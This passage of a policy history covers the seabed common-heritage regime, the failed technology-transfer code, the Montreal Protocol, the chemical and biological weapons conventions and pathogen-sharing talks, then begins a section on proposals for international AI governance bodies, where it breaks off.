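In 1970 the General Assembly adopted the common heritage principle with no votes against. By then coastal states were claiming ever wider zones, and Pardo calculated that these would take most of the known wealth of the seabed, including its oil and gas. In response, he drafted a treaty for the whole ocean. An international body would have managed fish as well as minerals beyond 200 miles from the coast, and coastal states would have paid contributions from inside that limit. The eventual convention applied common heritage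 to minerals only (Buttigieg 2016, *Arvid Pardo*). Both rich and poor coastal states wanted 200-mile zones, so both contributed to this loss.

### The New International Economic Order

Oil exporters roughly quadrupled the price of oil in late 1973, and other poor countries hoped to gain similar power over the terms on which they traded. In May 1974 the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. Its supporters, a bloc of developing countries called the Group of 77, wanted better prices for their raw materials, the right to nationalise foreign companies, rules for multinational firms, and access to technology on easier terms.

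That December the Assembly approved a charter of states' economic rights and duties by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it. Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind anyone, and the countries that voted against or abstained owned most of the technology that the others wanted. The Group of 77 therefore needed agreements that those countries would accept, and it sought them through a code on technology and the law of the sea.

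### The technology-transfer code

Technology transfer means passing know-how, equipment or licences to those who lack them. The *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1985), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, excluded the mere sale of goods. Licensing a tractor's design and training people to build it would count, but selling the tractor wouldn't.

Developing countries complained less that companies refused to sell technology than that they sold it on bad terms. Blair (1981), in *International Technology Transfer*, summarised the complaint as one about "unfair & onerous" conditions. Suppose a firm in Peru licenses a process for making fertiliser. The seller might require it to hand over any improvements for free, buy other technology that it doesn't need, do no research of its own, and never challenge the patent. The draft code listed such practices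 so that governments could curb them. Formal negotiations began in 1978, and the main positions were these:

| | Group of 77 | Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary guidelines |
| Test for a bad clause | Whether it harms the buyer's development | Whether it unreasonably restricts competition |
| Deals between a parent company and its subsidiary | The same rules as for strangers | Mostly exempt |
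| Disputes | The law of the buyer's country | The law and arbitrators that the parties choose |

The Soviet bloc wanted a ban on political discrimination, which would have covered Western controls on exports to communist countries.

By 1985 the parties had agreed on most of the text, and UNCTAD's draft marks the remaining disputes with brackets. The Western group wanted to add "unreasonably" to one forbidden practice after another, including limits on the buyer's research. Such clauses would then no longer break the code automatically. Someone would have to judge each contract, and the seller could usually offer a reason. The groups also hadn't agreed on a title for the chapter.

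Raghavan (1985) reported from Geneva that the negotiators worked until four in the morning on Saturday 1 June and gave up without agreeing on how the chapter would apply to multinational companies. Parent companies transfer a great deal of technology to their own subsidiaries, and a parent can charge its subsidiary a high royalty to move profits out of the country. The Group of 77 saw this as the abuse that most needed a rule, whereas Western governments saw it as a company's internal business.

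Consultations continued for years, but in 1992 an UNCTAD conference recognised that the conditions for full agreement did not exist (UNCTAD 1995). The Group of 77 had also lost bargaining power, because after the debt crisis of 1982 many of its members badly needed foreign investment and were poorly placed to make demands of the companies that might provide it. Some developing countries did use the draft as a model for their own laws.

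### How the Enterprise was meant to work

The conference on the law of the sea opened in December 1973 and finished its convention in 1982. Part XI covered the international seabed. The Group of 77 had wanted an international company to do all the mining, while the industrial countries had wanted an office that would only issue licences. As a compromise, an International Seabed Authority would license companies and states and would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

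A company that wanted to mine had to apply for an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data on both. The Authority then reserved one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries and left the other to the company. Because the company didn't know which part it would get, it had good reason to divide the area fairly, and the Authority received a surveyed site for free.

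The Enterprise would also need money and equipment. Member states would lend it half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee loans for the rest, in proportion to their UN dues. If it couldn't buy suitable technology on the open market on fair terms, companies with contracts would have to sell it theirs at a fair commercial price. Developing countries mining a reserved site would have the same right. Contractors could use another firm's equipment only if that firm promised in writing to sell to the Enterprise too. These duties would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

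Production limits protected countries that mined on land. For a period of 25 years, starting five years before the first commercial production, seabed mines together could produce no more nickel than

growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before production + 60% of the growth after that.

Suppose consumption rises from 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes in the five years before mining begins, and then to 900,000 tonnes. The ceiling is 100,000 + 0.6 × 100,000 = 160,000 tonnes. The convention reserved 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise, leaving 122,000 for everyone else.

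All of this concerned an industry that didn't exist. The negotiators knew they were relying on "assumptions which might prove to be wrong", as a United Nations summary of the conference put it. Pardo had warned in 1970 against putting detailed mining rules in a treaty that would be slow to amend. He was also never enthusiastic about the Enterprise, partly because he expected national claims to cover many of the best nodules and the Enterprise to have to compete with companies mining under national law.

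### The refusals and the 1994 agreement

The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign. President Reagan accepted most of the text, including the rules on navigation, but he objected to the forced sale of private technology, the production limits and the limited American influence in the Authority. He also objected that, after a review, three-quarters of the members could amend the seabed rules for everyone. The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and several other industrial countries had similar ones.

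By 1993 enough states had ratified the convention for it to take effect the next year, but nearly all of them were developing countries. An Authority without the rich countries would have had little money and no miners. UN Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar had begun informal talks in 1990, and in July 1994 these produced an agreement that rewrote Part XI:

| | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies must sell it if the Enterprise can't buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise uses the open market or joint ventures |
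| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| The Enterprise | Members fund its first mine | Members owe it nothing, and it must start through joint ventures |
| Decisions | Rich states can lose important votes | The main consumers or investors can block a decision |
| Amendments | Three-quarters of members can bind the rest | That power goes |
| Reserved sites | The Authority keeps one part | Unchanged |

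Buttigieg regrets the 1994 agreement and thinks it set aside the philosophy of common heritage for political reasons. But it brought Britain, Germany, Japan and most other industrial countries into the convention. President Clinton signed the agreement, though the US Senate has never approved the convention.

### Seabed mining in 2026

Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially, in international or national waters (Inside Climate News, *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre*, 2026). The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026) but still has no rules for mining. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists benefit sharing among the unresolved questions, 59 years after Pardo raised it. The Authority's annual session ended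 in the summer without agreement. The campaign group WWF counts more than 45 countries in favour of a moratorium (blue News, *Deep-sea mining*, 2026).

In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relies on the 1980 law, which Congress had meant as a stopgap until there was a treaty. In January 2026, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began to accept a single application for both exploration and mining. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the application. An environmental review and more public comment should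 follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

Part of this area overlaps with exploration contracts that the Authority gave to the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. The contracts cover reserved sites, which earlier applicants had surveyed and given up for the benefit of poorer countries. The two states sponsor the subsidiaries and expect some income, but a Canadian company controls the work. The rule set sites aside as intended, but without a funded Enterprise it largely failed to achieve its purpose.

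A mining ship is easy to see, so the chance of detection in the inspection formula is close to 1, and deterrence depends on the penalty and the lost benefits. The Authority has no power over a country that never joined, but it can act against the subsidiaries. A&O Shearman reports that the Authority's legal commission is investigating whether contractors broke their obligations. Legal 500 says companies mining under American permits could also face legal action in other countries. It's unclear whether members would refuse the metal.

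The rush has also put pressure on the Authority. Its head, Leticia Carvalho, said in March that she wanted the mining rules finished by the end of 2026, partly in response to the American plans. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* quotes a campaigner who counted more than 30 disagreements in the draft and doubted that adopting it would bring anyone back.

### The Moon and the patent rules

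The Moon Agreement of 1979 also used the phrase "common heritage of mankind". It committed its members to set up a regime for the Moon's resources when mining there was about to become feasible, and that regime was to share the benefits fairly. It had no Enterprise, production ceiling or duty to sell technology. Fewer than twenty countries have ever joined, and the United States, Russia and China aren't among them. American space enthusiasts lobbied hard against it, partly because they feared a version of Part XI in space. Since 2015 American law has let companies own the resources they extract in space.

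Poorer countries had more to bargain with in the trade talks that ended in 1994, because rich countries wanted other governments to enforce patents. The resulting agreement on trade-related aspects of intellectual property rights, known as TRIPS, requires members of the World Trade Organization to grant patents lasting at least twenty years from filing, and members can face trade sanctions if they don't. Poorer countries accepted it in exchange for better access to rich countries' textile and farm markets, and because the United States had been threatening trade penalties against countries with weak patent laws.

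TRIPS includes parts of the failed code. Article 40 allows governments to act against abusive licence terms but does not require them to. Its examples include terms that make licensees give the licensor exclusive rights to their improvements and terms that bar them from challenging a patent, both of which were in UNCTAD's draft. Article 66.2 goes further and says that developed countries "shall provide incentives" for their companies to transfer technology to the least developed members.

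The evidence that this clause worked is weak. The health-policy researcher Suerie Moon reviewed rich countries' reports on it from 1999 to 2007. Many of these countries had reported irregularly or not at all. Fewer than a third of the programmes they listed were specifically for the least developed members, and some weren't technology transfer in any ordinary sense. Without an agreed definition of technology transfer or a minimum amount, a government could report aid it would have given anyway.

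Stronger patents may have led to more technology transfer than the clause did. The economists Branstetter, Fisman and Foley studied American multinationals in sixteen countries that strengthened their patent laws in the 1980s and 1990s. After the reforms, subsidiaries there paid their parents more for technology and spent more on research, which suggests that the parents were sending more technology, not only charging more for it. However, none of the sixteen was among the least developed countries, and the gains came from transfers within multinational companies, the same kind of transfer over which the talks on the code had collapsed.

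### Bad design, or no need?

Critics of the seabed regime blame its design. A company would have had to survey two mine sites to get one, help equip a competitor, and accept a ceiling on its output, under rules that other countries could later change. Most industrial countries joined after the 1994 agreement removed these features, which partly supports the critics' view.

The mining record is evidence against the design explanation. In 1984 the United States licensed four groups of companies under its own law, with no Enterprise and no ceiling, and none of them ever mined. Nor has anyone mined under the softened rules in the three decades since 1994. Mero's cost estimates were far too low, and mines on land kept supplying nickel more cheaply than seabed mining could have. Defenders of the design explanation can reply that banks wouldn't lend on an American licence while most of the world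 disputed it. That probably made some difference in the 1980s, but it doesn't explain the lack of mining after 1994.

The industrial countries could refuse because they already had the technology and didn't need the seabed. They ignored the Moon Agreement, though it was far less demanding than Part XI, and let the technology transfer code lapse, though its text was fairly mild by 1985. When they needed poor countries to act, as with patents, they kept negotiating until they had a treaty with penalties. They also needed poorer countries to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals, and paid them to do so through a fund.

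The countries with money and technology needed little from the majority in the General Assembly, and this explains more of the failure than the convention's design does. The design mattered mainly because its most ambitious clauses gave reluctant governments a respectable reason to leave. A better draft might have kept the United States in the convention, but it would hardly have produced large transfers of money or technology, because the majority had little to withhold. Countries that now want a share of AI's gains face the same difficulty unless the companies or governments that own the systems need something from them.

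## The ozone layer, chemical weapons and biology, 1972 onward

The ozone treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention all cover substances or organisms with ordinary uses in industry, farming or medicine. Like the planners of atomic energy, their founders hoped to remove a danger while leaving peaceful uses alone. Nearly every country has joined all three, but the results differ widely. Countries have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the industrial countries that refused to finance seabed mining paid poorer ones to stop. Governments have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, but the Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors.

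### Cutting CFCs on a schedule

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that it was thinning drastically over Antarctica every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

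The protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used to put out fires. Richer countries had to freeze their CFC production and consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut both to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. The original *Montreal Protocol* let producers exceed the 50% limit by up to 15% of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries.

Nobody could measure the gas leaking from every refrigerator, so governments calculate consumption from company and customs records:

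consumption = production + imports − exports.

The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-12 (weight 1), exports 30 tonnes, and imports 20 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8). Its consumption is 100 − 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 86 weighted tonnes. If its limit is 80, it can cut whichever CFC is cheapest to replace.

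Scientists soon showed that halving CFCs wouldn't be enough. The negotiators had planned for this by letting the parties tighten the schedule through a decision called an adjustment. A government must propose an adjustment at least six months before a meeting. If the parties fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. An adjustment normally binds every party six months after the United Nations sends out notice, without new ratification. In 1990 the parties set 2000 as the richer countries' deadline for ending CFC production, and in 1992 they moved it up to 1996.

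The voting rule has changed in favour of poorer countries. At first, the two-thirds majority had to include countries responsible for at least half of all consumption, so the biggest users could together block a decision. A 1990 amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that serves the treaty), replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries.

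President Reagan had rejected the seabed convention partly because three-quarters of its members could change the mining rules for everyone. He accepted the Montreal Protocol, perhaps because its adjustments apply only to chemicals already listed and its original voting rule protected big users such as the United States.

Adding a chemical to the list is much slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States ratified the amendment in 2022.

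### Outsiders and latecomers

The protocol made it costly for countries to stay out by limiting their trade with members. From 1990, members couldn't import the listed chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they couldn't export to them either. They later restricted imports of non-members' refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. South Korea, which had recently built its own CFC plants and exported many products that used the gases, joined in 1992. The economist Scott Barrett sees these trade limits as central to the treaty's success, because each new member raised the cost of staying out for the remaining countries.

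Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person could postpone each cut by ten years. China and India, which both planned to make many more refrigerators, didn't think this was enough. They wanted money for the switch and access to the substitutes, which a few Western companies were patenting. Their growth could have undone much of what other countries achieved, so the threat of staying out gave them bargaining power that the Group of 77 had lacked in the seabed talks.

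In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays a country's extra costs of compliance, which for a factory means

cost of conversion + extra running costs for a limited time − savings.

If a refrigerator factory spends $1.2 million on new equipment and $300,000 more on the new gas, but saves $100,000 on materials, its extra cost is $1.4 million. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs the fund. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of each group.

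### The money and the results

Governments had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund by 2025, and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. It counts about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by how much they deplete ozone, as having ended since 1991. The payments work out at about $7,600 a tonne, though some of the money has gone to cutting HFCs, which don't count toward the tonnage.

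The fund also claims to have avoided greenhouse gas emissions at $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and estimates that developing countries avoided 51.1 billion tonnes between 1995 and 2021. The same page gives 2.2 billion tonnes for almost the same period, which would make the cost about $1.60 per tonne. That is still very cheap, but the gap shows how much such figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

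The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate and relies on governments' reports, but scientists can check the reported totals by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. When Russia and several of its neighbours admitted in the mid-1990s that they would miss the deadline for ending CFCs, the parties responded with aid, a timetable and limits on Russian exports.

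The system is now under some strain. Measurements of HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, don't match what governments report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties asked for more analysis in November 2026 and encouraged countries to share data, but they couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

At the same meeting, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. An expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The agreed amount is 41% to 57% of that estimate. The previous package was a record $965 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had asked for a similar amount again, according to KT Press'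 *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

### Was the ozone problem just easy?

Sceptics say the Montreal Protocol worked only because substitutes were cheap and few firms made the gases. Fewer than about twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of them. DuPont and its rivals could hope to earn more from patented substitutes than from CFCs, which many firms could make. The US Environmental Protection Agency also estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefit was still about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted. Cutting CFCs was therefore in the United States' interest whatever other countries did, so it did not face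 a prisoner's dilemma.

The timing weakens the sceptics' case, because the main substitute for CFCs in refrigerators wasn't yet on the market when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980 because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. Once producers knew CFCs would be phased out, they invested in substitutes, which arrived faster and at lower cost than many people in the industry had predicted. Electronics firms found they could often clean circuit boards with water-based products or skip the cleaning altogether.

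The treaty cut off supply from the few firms that made the gases, and so reached the many thousands of factories and workshops that used them. It was less effective with methyl bromide, a pesticide, because growers in some rich countries obtained exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline.

The sceptics are probably right that affordable substitutes were necessary, since governments were unlikely to give up refrigeration. But the treaty helped to create those substitutes, and their price in rich countries doesn't explain why China and India joined when their factories could have kept making CFCs.

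### Banning chemical weapons by purpose

A 1925 protocol banned using chemical and biological weapons in war but not possessing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also bans making and keeping chemical weapons and requires owners to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they do.

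The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A simple list of banned substances would have outlawed useful chemicals and missed new poisons. Chlorine, which the German army used to kill soldiers in 1915, is legal for purifying drinking water but is a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops a barrel of it on a town. Using the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was illegal even though it wasn't on any of the convention's lists, which the parties amended only in 2019.

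The lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look:

| Group | Example | Ordinary uses | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Some, such as inks | Inspection of plants, usually above 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Many, such as plastics | Inspection of plants above 200 tonnes a year |
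| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Very many | Inspection of plants above 200 tonnes a year |

Companies report what they make to their government, which passes the information to the OPCW. The OPCW then selects plants to inspect, giving 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 chemicals and five days' notice for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and may take samples. Their main aim is to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals.

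The OPCW has carried out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year, and roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. An average plant could therefore expect inspectors about once every 20 years, though they visit Schedule 2 plants more often. If the chance of detection is 1 in 20, the penalty and lost benefits must together exceed 20 times the gain from cheating to satisfy p(L + b) > 1. Intelligence agencies and informers raise the chance of detection, but a sensible cheat would use an undeclared site, which routine inspections don't reach.

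Chemical companies mostly supported these rules. American firms helped the negotiators test inspection methods and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention in 1997. The convention restricts trade with non-members, and the industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out.

### Inspections that nobody requests

Challenge inspections are supposed to deal with undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous or abusive. The inspected country can cover up sensitive equipment or limit access to some rooms to protect unrelated secrets, but it must then try to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other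 way.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal how it knew about the site, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a request in return. Optimists think the threat alone deters cheating. This is hard to test, but the longer governments hesitate despite strong suspicions, the less a cheat has to fear. Syria is the clearest case of this hesitation, because governments that suspected it of keeping weapons relied on other kinds of investigation.

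### The stockpiles and Syria

Eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes. Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, finished destroying its stockpile in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, 2026). Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

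Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy by 2014. But President Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW team that was identifying those responsible, so in 2018 the convention's members voted to let the OPCW identify them itself.

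In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished any member this way. Investigators had detected the violations and identified Syria as responsible, but the suspension was a tiny penalty for a government fighting for survival, and Russia protected Syria from anything worse.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened sites to inspectors. The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Assad's government declared weapons at 26 locations and that the OPCW suspects about 100 more. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's vote. Inspectors confirmed in August that 42 of the bombs were gone, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy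 of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). As in South Africa, inspectors got much further once the government wanted to disarm.

The convention's hardest problem now involves a more powerful country, Russia. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government accuses Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids, and asks the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia denies breaking the convention.

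### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Like the later chemical treaty, it bases its ban on purpose, prohibiting germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has 189 parties, according to Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because its main sponsors didn't think they needed them. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for germs in a country with nuclear weapons. Britain proposed handling biological weapons separately from chemical ones, since armies valued poison gas more and would want inspections before giving it up. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors anyway. A country that suspects a violation can complain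 to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. No country did so until 2022, when Russia made accusations about laboratories in Ukraine and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

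A biological ban is also harder to check than a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors can compare stocks because plutonium doesn't multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour would have about a trillion descendants after 20 hours if it never ran out of food. A country could therefore keep a few vials and grow a stockpile when it wanted one, using much the same equipment that makes vaccines.

### The collapse of 2001

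Governments began negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would visit some of them at random, and members could request investigations of suspicious sites or outbreaks. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amount of editing would fix it. That December it proposed ending the talks, and they have not resumed in that form.

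American officials argued that inspection visits wouldn't catch cheats but would expose company secrets and the country's defences against germ attacks. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 lawful sites and one secret weapons site, and they spot the weapons site 90% of the time but wrongly suspect 1% of the lawful ones. They would raise about eleven alarms, about ten of them false. Each false alarm could damage an innocent company, and a few could discredit the inspectors.

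Supporters replied that the visits weren't meant to catch cheats on their own. A government with a secret programme would have to keep its declarations, staff and equipment consistent with a cover story for years, and an inconsistency could justify an investigation. Experience in Iraq partly supports this argument. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, which feeds bacteria, and couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But those inspectors had far greater powers than the draft protocol would have granted, and they still needed four years to get that admission.

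The talks faced obstacles besides the United States. American drug companies opposed random visits, whereas chemical companies had supported their own treaty. China, Iran and some other developing countries wanted an end to the export controls that Western governments coordinated among themselves, much as they had objected to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A milder American response would have kept the talks alive but might not have produced a treaty.

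Members of the Biological Weapons Convention still disagree over export restrictions. A working group has until the 2027 review conference to agree on ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reported after the August session that five negotiating days remained. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but some wanted easier access to biological technology while others defended their right to restrict exports. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any new measures must also cover attacks on farming and equipment, and threats that AI makes possible.

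### Samples for vaccines

Poorer countries can also bargain with samples of germs. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu with the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies in rich countries were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed that countries would share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and that manufacturers receiving them would sign contracts promising some of their products or other help in return.

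The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend this exchange to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous germs and their genetic data. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO 20% of its output of relevant vaccines, medicines and tests, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, sets out these terms in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

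The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which means giving countries a share of the gains from what they supply. Suerie Moon, the researcher who had reviewed rich countries' reports on technology transfer, said in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026) that poorer countries want "ironclad guarantees" that sharing a sample will later bring them medicines. Richer countries fear that conditions would slow research. In January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genome of the new coronavirus on a public database, so companies could start designing vaccines without waiting for a sample.

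The same speed weakens the poorer countries' position. A country can withhold a physical sample, but it has nothing left to withhold once anyone can download the sequence. Some governments therefore want a closed database whose users must register and sign contracts with the WHO. *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times) reports that in July 2026 developed countries were asking for anonymous access, which would make it very hard to show which company owed anything. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, describes further disagreements in September over which germs, laboratories and databases the system should include.

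Negotiators missed the original May 2026 deadline for the pandemic agreement's annex. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, though one of the chairs reported "significant progress", according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds will follow between January and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex.

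Even a finished annex would have gaps. The United States, home to several leading vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026. A contract with a manufacturer wouldn't necessarily stop the manufacturer's government from blocking exports, as India did in 2021 when it needed the doses at home.

### What biology lacked

Two successes, one of them with a serious breach, are a small sample to draw rules from. No treaty could remove biology's natural disadvantages, but governments could still change those that come from their decisions. For example, trade limits and a fund would give countries more reason to join and comply, but without a better way to detect cheating, they would mostly reward governments for promising to comply.

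| | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Gases in the air, and trade records | Stockpiles, factories and chemical traces | Little, since a few vials can become a stockpile |
| Main industry | Came to support global limits | Helped design inspections | American drug firms opposed random visits |
| Cost of staying out | Trade bans | Trade limits | Almost none |
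| Help for poorer members | A fund of several billion dollars | Some training and protection | A promise of cooperation with no large budget |
| Updating the rules | Adjustments bind all members | Members can amend the schedules without new ratification | Consensus at conferences about every five years |
| Permanent staff | A secretariat and a fund | Several hundred, including inspectors | A support unit of a few people |

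## Proposals for international AI bodies, 2018 to 2026

The first proposals for international AI bodies were modest. In 2018 the lawyer Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith suggested an International AI Organisation that would meet in a neutral country and issue voluntary standards. That year France and Canada wanted a panel of experts like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but *International AI Institutions* records that they ended up with a looser partnership. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people proposed much stronger bodies, including inspectorates, trade clubs and a laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced work.

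### One body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether states should create one organisation for AI or leave it to many. They looked for lessons in existing regimes for trade, the environment and security.

A single body usually has more political influence than several separate ones. World Trade Organization members can win permission to retaliate against a country that breaks the rules, but few of the many separate environmental treaties have anything comparable. One organisation is also cheaper for small countries, which can't send delegates to a dozen meetings.

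A central body takes years to negotiate and is hard to change afterwards. If it fails, or if a few states capture it, there is no other body to take over. Strict rules also discourage countries from joining, and a body that every country joins tends to adopt only the rules its least willing member will accept.

When several bodies cover the same issue, governments that dislike one can turn to another. Rich countries did this with patents, which they moved from a UN agency into the trade talks that produced TRIPS. Whether this is a drawback of having several bodies depends on which governments do it.

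Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether existing efforts would coordinate on their own. This was reasonable advice in 2020, though a technology is often hard to control by the time its effects are clear, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

### Two surveys from 2023

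Ho and colleagues sketched four possible bodies. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such bodies would oversee.

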